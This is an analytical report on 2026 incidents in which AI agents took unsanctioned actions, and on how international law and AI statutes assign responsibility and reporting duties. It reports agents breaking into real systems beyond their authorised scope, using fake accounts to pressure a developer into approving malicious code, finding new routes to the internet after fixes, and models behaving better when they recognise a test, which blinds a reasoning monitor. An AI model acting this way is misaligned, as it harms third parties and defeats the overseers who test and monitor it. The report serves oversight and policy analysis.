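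The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other evaluation, the only case here in which a government body was running the agents. It had given them internet access so that they could fetch tools, but had authorised them to attack only simulated networks. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the behaviour as sustained and directed at real people and organisations. For example, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI does not think that any real-world harm resulted, but it had not anticipated behaviour this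 severe, as Scientific American reported in *AI agents went rogue again*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Who noticed first | From the event to discovery | From discovery to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | About two days after agents reached its production servers | OpenAI came forward about a day after it made the connection |
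| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic | Around three months or more for the earliest | Three days |
| Anthropic's fourth case | Anthropic | About seven months | At most about five weeks |
| AISI's evaluation | AISI | Three days after testing began | Six days, to OpenAI |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion itself. It runs a large technical platform and used AI to sort through its security alerts. Most hospitals and ministries probably lack that capability. A government that relied on reports from victims would have missed most of these cases.

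The developers found their incidents largely by searching stored transcripts, most of them after OpenAI's July announcement gave them a reason to look. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how hard companies search. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines may keep no transcripts, leaving nothing to search later.

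Notification in the Medicare case was slow even after discovery. OpenAI took at least four weeks to contact a government, whereas Anthropic took three days to contact companies with which it had no known prior dealings. The size of OpenAI's review may explain part of the delay, since staff had to establish what had happened in one run among billions, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI used a public mailbox.

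### How far the evidence goes

The best reason for caution in interpreting these incidents is that the conditions were unusual. In every case except the Medicare one, people had instructed the agents to hack something and had removed safeguards to see how well the agents could do it. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could drop more than 100-fold when it added ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic says the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents.

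The cases are also less independent than they look, because all four of Anthropic's and one of OpenAI's came from exercises built by Irregular. Shared weaknesses in that company's test environments may have contributed to all five. In the summer, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The case for a pattern is stronger now, because the AISI and Medicare incidents happened in separate set-ups.

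Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare incident is the hardest to explain away because nobody had told OpenAI's model to carry one out. A single such case among billions of runs suggests that the behaviour is rare, assuming the review caught most cases. But companies run agents so often that even a very low rate could produce incidents regularly, some of them in other countries' government systems.

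The harm was limited in all the reported cases, partly because of luck and partly because of what the agents were trying to do. The agents that controlled a production server at Hugging Face could have done a lot of damage, but they were looking for help with a test. None of the cases meets the strict definition of loss of control, because people could still stop the agents without great difficulty or loss once they decided to. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it. OpenAI's repair in early July did not last, because agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet once testing resumed. In these cases, people did not understand early enough what the agents were doing.

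It is unclear whether newer models are safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the tests are weak evidence of how these models would act elsewhere. Monitoring has a related weakness. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

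### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of mid-July, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in its previous report. METR's researchers reviewed that rating in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

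The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

Agents' limited capabilities are reassuring only while those limits last. At the pace measured by the UN's scientific panel, the length of tasks that agents can manage would have doubled again between July and December. Better safeguards could make up for that, but METR attributed little of the current reassurance to existing safeguards.

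METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review from November, was based on much fuller access, including to extensive non-public data. It examines the risk that AI systems speed up AI research. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

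## Who answers under international law when an AI system harms another country?

No treaty assigns responsibility for harm that an AI agent causes abroad, so governments must rely on the general rules of state responsibility. The standard text is the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts widely accept them as an accurate statement of custom, the unwritten law that binds every state.

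### Breach and attribution

Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct, including a failure to act, is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state if it counts as the state's own, which private conduct normally doesn't. If a French tourist burgles a house in Rome, for example, the burglary isn't attributable to France. Four of the articles matter most for AI agents.

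| Article | Conduct counts as the state's when | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | An organ of the state, such as a ministry or an army, carries it out | An army's agent enters a foreign network |
| 5 | A private body carries it out while using governmental powers that the law gives it | A company uses agents to run border checks for the state |
| 8 | People carry it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A contractor's agent attacks a target that an intelligence service picked |
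| 11 | The state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | A government defends a company's break-in and takes over the operation |

Article 7 adds that the conduct of state organs and of bodies with governmental powers still counts as an act of the state when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. A ministry therefore could not easily escape responsibility by showing that its AI agent had disobeyed. The rule may already apply to the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. The unsanctioned actions that agents took during its tests are closer to acts of a state than anything that happened at OpenAI or Anthropic. Those actions would be wrongful only if they also breached an obligation to another country, and the institute does not think they caused any real-world harm.

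For private developers, the most relevant rule is article 8, and the main dispute is over how much control it requires. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but it did not attribute all their acts to the United States. Attribution would have required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses. In its commentary on article 8, the International Law Commission (2001) interprets the judgment to mean that general dependence and support are not enough.

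A UN war crimes tribunal used a looser test in *Tadić* (1999), requiring only that a state have "overall control" of an armed group. This meant the state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, not just fund and equip it. The commission points out that the tribunal was dealing with the criminal responsibility of individuals, not of states. The International Court of Justice kept the stricter test in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

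The choice between overall control and effective control would matter a great deal for AI. A government that finances a frontier developer, gives it access to chips and helps plan its military work might have overall control of some projects, but it would not have effective control of an individual agent's decision to enter a foreign server.

### What a state has to know

A state can also answer for failing to prevent harm by others. The duty to prevent such harm, called due diligence, is usually traced to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington state. The tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.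 It awarded damages and set limits on the smelter's operation. The case is a somewhat weak precedent because Canada had already agreed to pay for proven damage.

*Corfu Channel* (1949) is more useful for judging what a state knew. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because a state must not "knowingly" let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, so the court inferred that nobody could have laid them without Albania noticing, and held that it should have warned the ships.

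In Bosnia's case, the court said that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The court limited this rule to the Genocide Convention, though lawyers often apply it to other harms.

It is unclear what the equivalent knowledge would be for AI agents. If a government must know about the particular intrusion, the duty would hardly ever apply in time, since OpenAI itself discovered the Medicare intrusion almost two months late. If it is enough to know that agents of this kind sometimes break into other people's systems, every government with a frontier developer has known since the summer of 2026, and the duty would call for general precautions such as testing rules and incident reporting. *Trail Smelter* gives some support to this second reading, because nobody had to predict where a given cloud of smoke would drift.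 However, the Tallinn Manual, an influential restatement of international law for cyber operations, takes the view that states have to stop harmful operations they know about but do not have to take general preventive measures.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that due diligence arguably covers harm from a malfunctioning agent as well as from misuse. It also warns that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, whereas an agent's actions may be unpredictable. This seems to be a smaller problem than it looks, because a state can foresee the type of harm an agent might cause without knowing who will be harmed or when.

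A more basic dispute is whether the duty applies online at all. The commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, cover harm through physical consequences. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents could be made to respect treaties, cites the legal scholar Talita Dias's finding that most states with a public position apply due diligence to online harm too. The United States is an exception. It said in a 2021 statement for the UN that it had not identified the state practice needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation under international law.

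### Australia's claim against the United States

In the Medicare case, where an OpenAI model entered an Australian government website, none of the four grounds for attributing the intrusion to the United States is met. OpenAI is not a state organ, and looking up medical spending is not a governmental power that US law gave it. Cory Alpert notes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion that Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion. There is also no sign that the US government has adopted the intrusion as its own.

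Australia's remaining option is to claim that the United States breached a duty of due diligence. It would have to show that the duty binds the United States, that the US government knew enough, and that the harm was serious enough. The United States disputes that the duty binds it.

On the second point, Australia has one piece of evidence. On 2 June, 16 days before the intrusion, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to prioritise certain prosecutions. According to the legal news site Above the Law, these include cases against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully and then use the data for an unlawful purpose. So the US government knew that agents could break into computers. But the order was about misuse, and it doesn't show that the government knew a company's research runs might reach a foreign ministry. The Hugging Face break-in would have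 been a much better warning, but it came in July, after the intrusion. Australia's own published position makes its case harder still, because in 2017 it said that a state should take reasonable steps when it is aware of a wrongful act from its territory and able to stop it.

Harm is the weakest point in Australia's case. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the system had not been compromised in any way. A lawyer for the United States would quote him to argue that there was little harm. States also disagree on whether merely entering another government's network violates its sovereignty. If an American intelligence agency had read the same files, many governments would have called it spying, which international law does not clearly forbid in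 peacetime. Australia would have a better argument if the model turned out to have disrupted a public service.

The facts could also support a claim for failure to warn. OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least four weeks before it told Australia. If OpenAI had told US officials first and they had not warned Australia, Australia could invoke *Corfu Channel*, where Albania's failure to warn was part of the wrong.

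A successful claim would entitle Australia to reparation and, where circumstances require, guarantees that the breach will not happen again. However, Australia would probably have no court to go to, because the International Court of Justice needs both states' consent and the United States withdrew its general consent during the Nicaragua case. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access and for its own response, but the apology does not commit the US government to anything. A formal protest to Washington might still be worth making, because the United States could then hardly argue that it had no warning if another American AI agent entered an Australian system in the same way.

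### Crimes that nobody intended

Australia can pursue OpenAI instead of the United States. Marles said a taskforce would examine whether the intrusion broke Australian law and whether that law is fit for AI. The basic Australian offence of unauthorised access requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which binds both Australia and the United States, also requires states to criminalise intentional access. It requires them to hold companies liable when poor supervision allowed an offence, but only if a person acting under the company's authority committed it. If nobody at OpenAI meant to enter the portal, there may be no person who committed the offence.

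American hacking law has the same difficulty because it assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks the main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, can still apply. The firm relies on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him.

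The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* replies that even the offences aimed at carelessness require intentional access first. Morris intended his program to get into other people's computers, although he did not intend the damage. His case would help against a developer who released an agent to break in somewhere and underestimated the consequences, but it would help less against one who wanted only a table of medical spending. Above the Law doubts that even the Hugging Face test was criminally reckless, because removing safeguards is normal in such tests and OpenAI had tried to contain the model.

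A ruling on Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for users, suggests that responsibility may fall on whoever gives an agent its task. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). This may protect developers when customers direct their agents. It would protect OpenAI less in the Medicare case, where the company both built the model and set the task. But the court was considering access that the user had asked for, and OpenAI hadn't asked for any access to the portal's non-public files.

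*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes to avoid the problem by treating intent as a legal tool rather than a description of someone's state of mind. Courts already infer, impute and even invent intent when they decide whom to blame. They could attribute an agent's apparently intentional conduct to an identifiable human principal without making the agent a legal person. This seems reasonable for damages and perhaps for corporate fines. It is much harder to accept for prison sentences, since the defendant might have had no idea what the agent was doing.

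According to the law firm Mallesons, organisations in Australia will in many cases be liable under civil law for what their AI agents do, including in negligence. But others find civil law inadequate. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the gaps in liability are largest for model developers.

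*Treaty-Following AI* describes state responsibility as an objective regime, in which the mental state of whoever acted is in principle irrelevant. Unless the obligation requires intent, a state can be responsible for a break-in by an AI system even if nobody could be convicted of a crime for it.

### Force and lawful responses

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other. Under the usual test, a cyber operation counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of an attack with ordinary weapons. An AI agent that copied files would not meet this test, but one that caused deaths by shutting down a power grid in winter probably would, provided that its conduct was attributable to a state.

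It is less clear whether an accident can count as a use of force. The International Court of Justice gave some support to requiring intent in *Oil Platforms* (2003), when the United States argued that it had acted in self-defence against Iran. The court considered whether Iran had aimed its alleged attacks specifically at the United States, and whether anyone had laid a particular mine to harm American ships. People who had lost relatives in the blackout might not accept that intent should matter, but if a government treats every malfunction as force, the other side may do the same.

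The victim's options depend heavily on whether another state is responsible:

- **Unfriendly but lawful acts.** Australia could stop buying OpenAI's products or cancel an official visit. It needs no proof of a breach, because it was never obliged to do either.
- **Countermeasures.** The victim may break an obligation of its own towards the responsible state, such as a trade commitment, in order to make that state comply with the law. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and the victim normally has to demand compliance first. They are lawful only against a state that has itself committed a wrong. If Australia took them over the Medicare incident and its due diligence claim proved unfounded, Australia would be the one in breach.
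- **Necessity.** Under article 25, a state may breach an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state.
- **Self-defence.** A state may use necessary and proportionate force against an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice reserves for the gravest uses of force. The United States does not accept that threshold. States also disagree about whether the attacker has to be a state.

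The plea of necessity fits a runaway AI system best, because the victim state does not have to show that anyone did wrong. Suppose that copies of an agent are attacking hospitals from rented servers in a third country whose government does not respond. Remotely disabling those servers might be lawful if nothing else would work in time. If the government does respond and consents, the plea is unnecessary. A state that contributed to the danger cannot use the plea, which could exclude a country whose own agency released the agent. It is also unsettled whether the servers' owner must be compensated.

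In *Corfu Channel*, the court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, Britain had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence. A victim state that entered foreign servers to copy an AI agent's logs could face a similar argument.

Self-defence carries the greatest risk of error. Alpert describes an incident in September 2026 in which US forces prepared to intercept a ship they believed China was using to move nuclear weapon components. Officials then found that a chatbot had made up the intelligence. The chatbot had not attacked anything, but a military response would have been an act of the United States under article 4, whatever had caused the mistake.

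### Liability without fault

Some treaties avoid most of these arguments by imposing liability regardless of fault. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. This includes private launches, so a state can be liable even if a company owned the satellite. For damage in space, the claimant still has to prove fault.

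Only one case has really tested the Space Liability Convention. In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed roughly 6 million and accepted 3 million in 1981. The Soviet Union did not admit liability. Strict liability did not produce full or quick payment, but it meant Canada didn't have to prove negligence inside a Soviet space programme it could not inspect.

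The claim also raised the question of whether damage includes the cost of responding to an incident, which AI incidents will raise again. The convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, but Canada was mainly asking for the cost of finding and removing debris. In the Medicare case, too, most of the known cost comes from working out what happened. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, asks what the company owes the officials who had to do that work. If an AI liability treaty copied the convention's definition, those officials might not be entitled to any compensation.

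Nuclear treaties make the operator pay instead of the state. Under the Paris Convention (1960) and the Vienna Convention (1963), the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without fault, up to a limit, and must carry insurance or other financial security. Claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The conventions largely protect suppliers from claims, so victims do not have to work out which part failed and who made it. The system's weakness is that it binds only countries that join. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to other countries.

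The space model gives governments a direct reason to supervise their companies. The nuclear model is probably better at getting victims paid, because an insurer is easier to collect from than a foreign state. However, if a treaty copied the nuclear model's protection for suppliers, the business that deployed an agent would be liable and the model's developer would not, which would widen the gap that Rossini describes. Both models also assume that someone can identify the source of the harm. A satellite can be traced by its orbit and a nuclear plant by its location, but an open-weight model running on hijacked computers may have no identifiable operator.

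### Proposals to attribute agents' acts

*Treaty-Following AI* considers a new liability treaty possible but slow. For agents that states deploy, it favors reinterpreting the existing articles on state responsibility so that the agent's conduct counts as the state's. It gives three possible grounds. An agent might be a de facto state organ because it depends completely on computing power the state supplies. The state might have effective control of it under article 8. Or the state might adopt its conduct under article 11, although it is uncertain whether a state can do this in advance. The paper rejects international legal personality for AI agents because this would separate them from the states that should answer for them.

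One objection is that the commission's commentary requires every act of a state to include "some action or omission" by people. Some lawyers conclude that current law cannot treat an AI agent as a state agent. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that the commentary requires only "some" human action, and that choosing, configuring and prompting the agent may be enough. This reply is fairly convincing for an agent that a ministry starts on purpose, and a treaty could settle the matter in one sentence.

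Another objection is that a state can't have effective control of an agent that has gone out of control. The article answers that control over machines works differently from control over people. A state influences a militia by threatening to withdraw support, but it can halt an agent directly by cutting off its computing power. The Tallinn Manual counts the ability to order an operation to stop as a sign of effective control. But the ability to halt an agent is useful only if somebody knows when to use it, and OpenAI's staff did not know in June. The argument fails altogether once an agent has copied itself to machines that the state does not run. For such cases, a state organ's responsibility under article 7 is a safer basis than control, because it does not depend on whether the state could still stop the agent.

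None of this applies to private developers, which were behind most of the known incidents. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty could make each member responsible for violations by any AI agent operating from its territory. Australia would have had a much simpler claim if both countries had joined such a treaty and it had prohibited the intrusion. That responsibility would also give governments a strong motive to regulate, but it means the United States and China, which host most frontier developers, would have the most to lose by signing. Territory is also an awkward test, because an American agent might act for a Brazilian user from an Irish server. The space convention deals with a similar problem by allowing several launching states. Each is liable to the victim for the whole amount and can then recover a share from the others.

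## What do existing AI laws require of developers?

Until governments agree on such a treaty, developers' duties to prevent loss of control come from national and regional laws. The rules that explicitly mention loss of control are mainly from the European Union, a few US states and China. Most of the binding rules require companies to assess their own models and report serious incidents to a regulator. None clearly requires a company to warn a foreign government if its model has entered that government's systems.

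### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". In practice these are the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such risk. The companies must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act sets out these duties only briefly, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that describes one way to fulfil them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it still have the same duties under the Act.

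The Code names four risks that signatories must assess for every such model: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is broader than Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires that control be costly or impossible to regain.

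A signatory first writes scenarios for how it could lose control of the model. It must then test the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the signatory can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The signatory estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and compares the model with risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. If the risk is unacceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the signatory must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it until it has fixed the problem. Before release, it reports its findings and measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

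The company sets the tiers itself, which is the procedure's weak point. A company could follow every step and still reach a conclusion that outsiders find poorly supported, as METR found with Anthropic's risk report.

Signatories also promise to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
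| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, which can be long after the event. OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI should have told the AI Office by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Australia.

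It is unclear whether the Act's reporting duty applied. The Act defines a serious incident by much the same harms as the table, but doesn't list cybersecurity breaches. A breach that causes no injury or damage might therefore be reportable under the Code but not under the Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian case to the AI Office. LawAI recommends interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

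Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused, complaining that it goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

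The duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

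### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These summaries are useful because most of the models in the 2026 incidents were running in tests rather than serving customers.

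The duty to report incidents is much narrower. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.
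3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The law doesn't define loss of control. Since none of the known break-ins of 2026 injured anyone or caused close to a billion dollars in damage, they would be reportable only under the fourth heading, if at all.

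A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. These apply to large frontier developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group.

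New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law, including its narrower definition of an incident. The final act also leaves out third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

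New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. To enforce the act, the state is also setting up an office, funded by fees on developers, within its Department of Financial Services (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*).

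Illinois has passed a similar law, which its emergency management agency administers, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes.

### Washington

The United States has no federal statute of this kind, and the federal government has opposed the states' attempts to fill the gap, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would set uniform national rules on independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A Senate draft would go further by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, and it would also override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)).

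The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry may reveal what the companies knew about their incidents and when, but it covers past incidents and does not set a deadline for reporting new ones.

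### China

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee and the country's cybersecurity emergency centre published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework includes preventing loss of control among its principles and recommends that people keep the final say over important decisions. It is guidance, so a company cannot be fined merely for ignoring it, although Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into standards and rules.

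China's binding duties are based on older ideas and have other aims. Since 2023, companies have had to put many public generative AI services through a security assessment before launch, mainly to control content. Models that a company uses only internally fall outside those rules. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most other operators, much faster than any deadline in Europe or America. But the duty falls on the operator of the affected network. A Chinese hospital would have to report that an agent had broken into its systems, but a Chinese developer whose agent had broken into a hospital abroad does not seem to have an equivalent duty.

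### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. It opened for signature in September 2024 but isn't in force, as it needs five ratifications, including at least three from the council's member states (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU's ratification doesn't count towards the three because the EU isn't a member of the council.

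The convention would add little protection against loss of control even if it were in force. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves each state considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so European developers would have few new duties. The convention calls for members to share useful information about AI's effects on human rights "as appropriate", but it doesn't require them to send warnings by a deadline.

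States also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who considers the convention's principles so broad and "fraught with caveats" that it may be hard to enforce. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, as EU Monitor notes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. An intelligence agency's AI agents could therefore be the least regulated, although a state is most clearly responsible under international law for what its own agents do.

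### One incident under seven sets of rules

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What a company must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
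| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal law | Proposals only | Nothing specific to frontier AI | None | None specific to frontier AI |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Nothing binding | None | None |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | In force | Significant incidents on the company's own network | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Fines under other Chinese laws |
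| Council of Europe convention | Not in force | Nothing directly | None | None |

Suppose a large American developer is testing an unreleased model in New York. The model's task is to summarise trade statistics, but it gets into a server at Chile's foreign ministry and reads several hundred internal documents. Nobody is hurt. The company sells other models in Europe, has signed the Code and falls under California's law. Its staff discover the intrusion on Monday, 1 March 2027.

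| Who might have to be told | Does the company have a duty? | By when |
|---|---|---|
| New York's new AI office | Only if the model also deceived the company in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk | 4 March |
| The EU's AI Office | Probably under the Code, if the breach is serious, but less clearly under the Act | 6 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Only on the same condition as in New York | 16 March |
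| The US federal government | No specific duty | No deadline |
| Chile | No duty under any of these laws | No deadline |

The European entry is also uncertain because the AI Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before the company puts it on the market. The Code covers incidents over a model's whole lifecycle, including development, but the company could argue that the Act doesn't yet apply to an unreleased model. This argument would be weaker if the model were a new version of one already on sale in Europe.

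Chile could still find out indirectly. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, which could then tell Chile. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", a phrase that might include foreign ones. But neither state has to share reports, and the company probably doesn't have to file one with either. The AI Office has no clear duty to tell Chile either. If the ministry belonged to an EU country, it would be somewhat more likely to find out, because the Code also provides for reports to national authorities where applicable.

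Ordinary data protection law doesn't solve the problem, because it usually requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. Here that is the ministry, which doesn't know about the intrusion. The victim therefore depends on the developer choosing to tell it, and Australia waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare intrusion. Governments could also close this gap by alerting each other directly.

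### How the laws reach foreign developers

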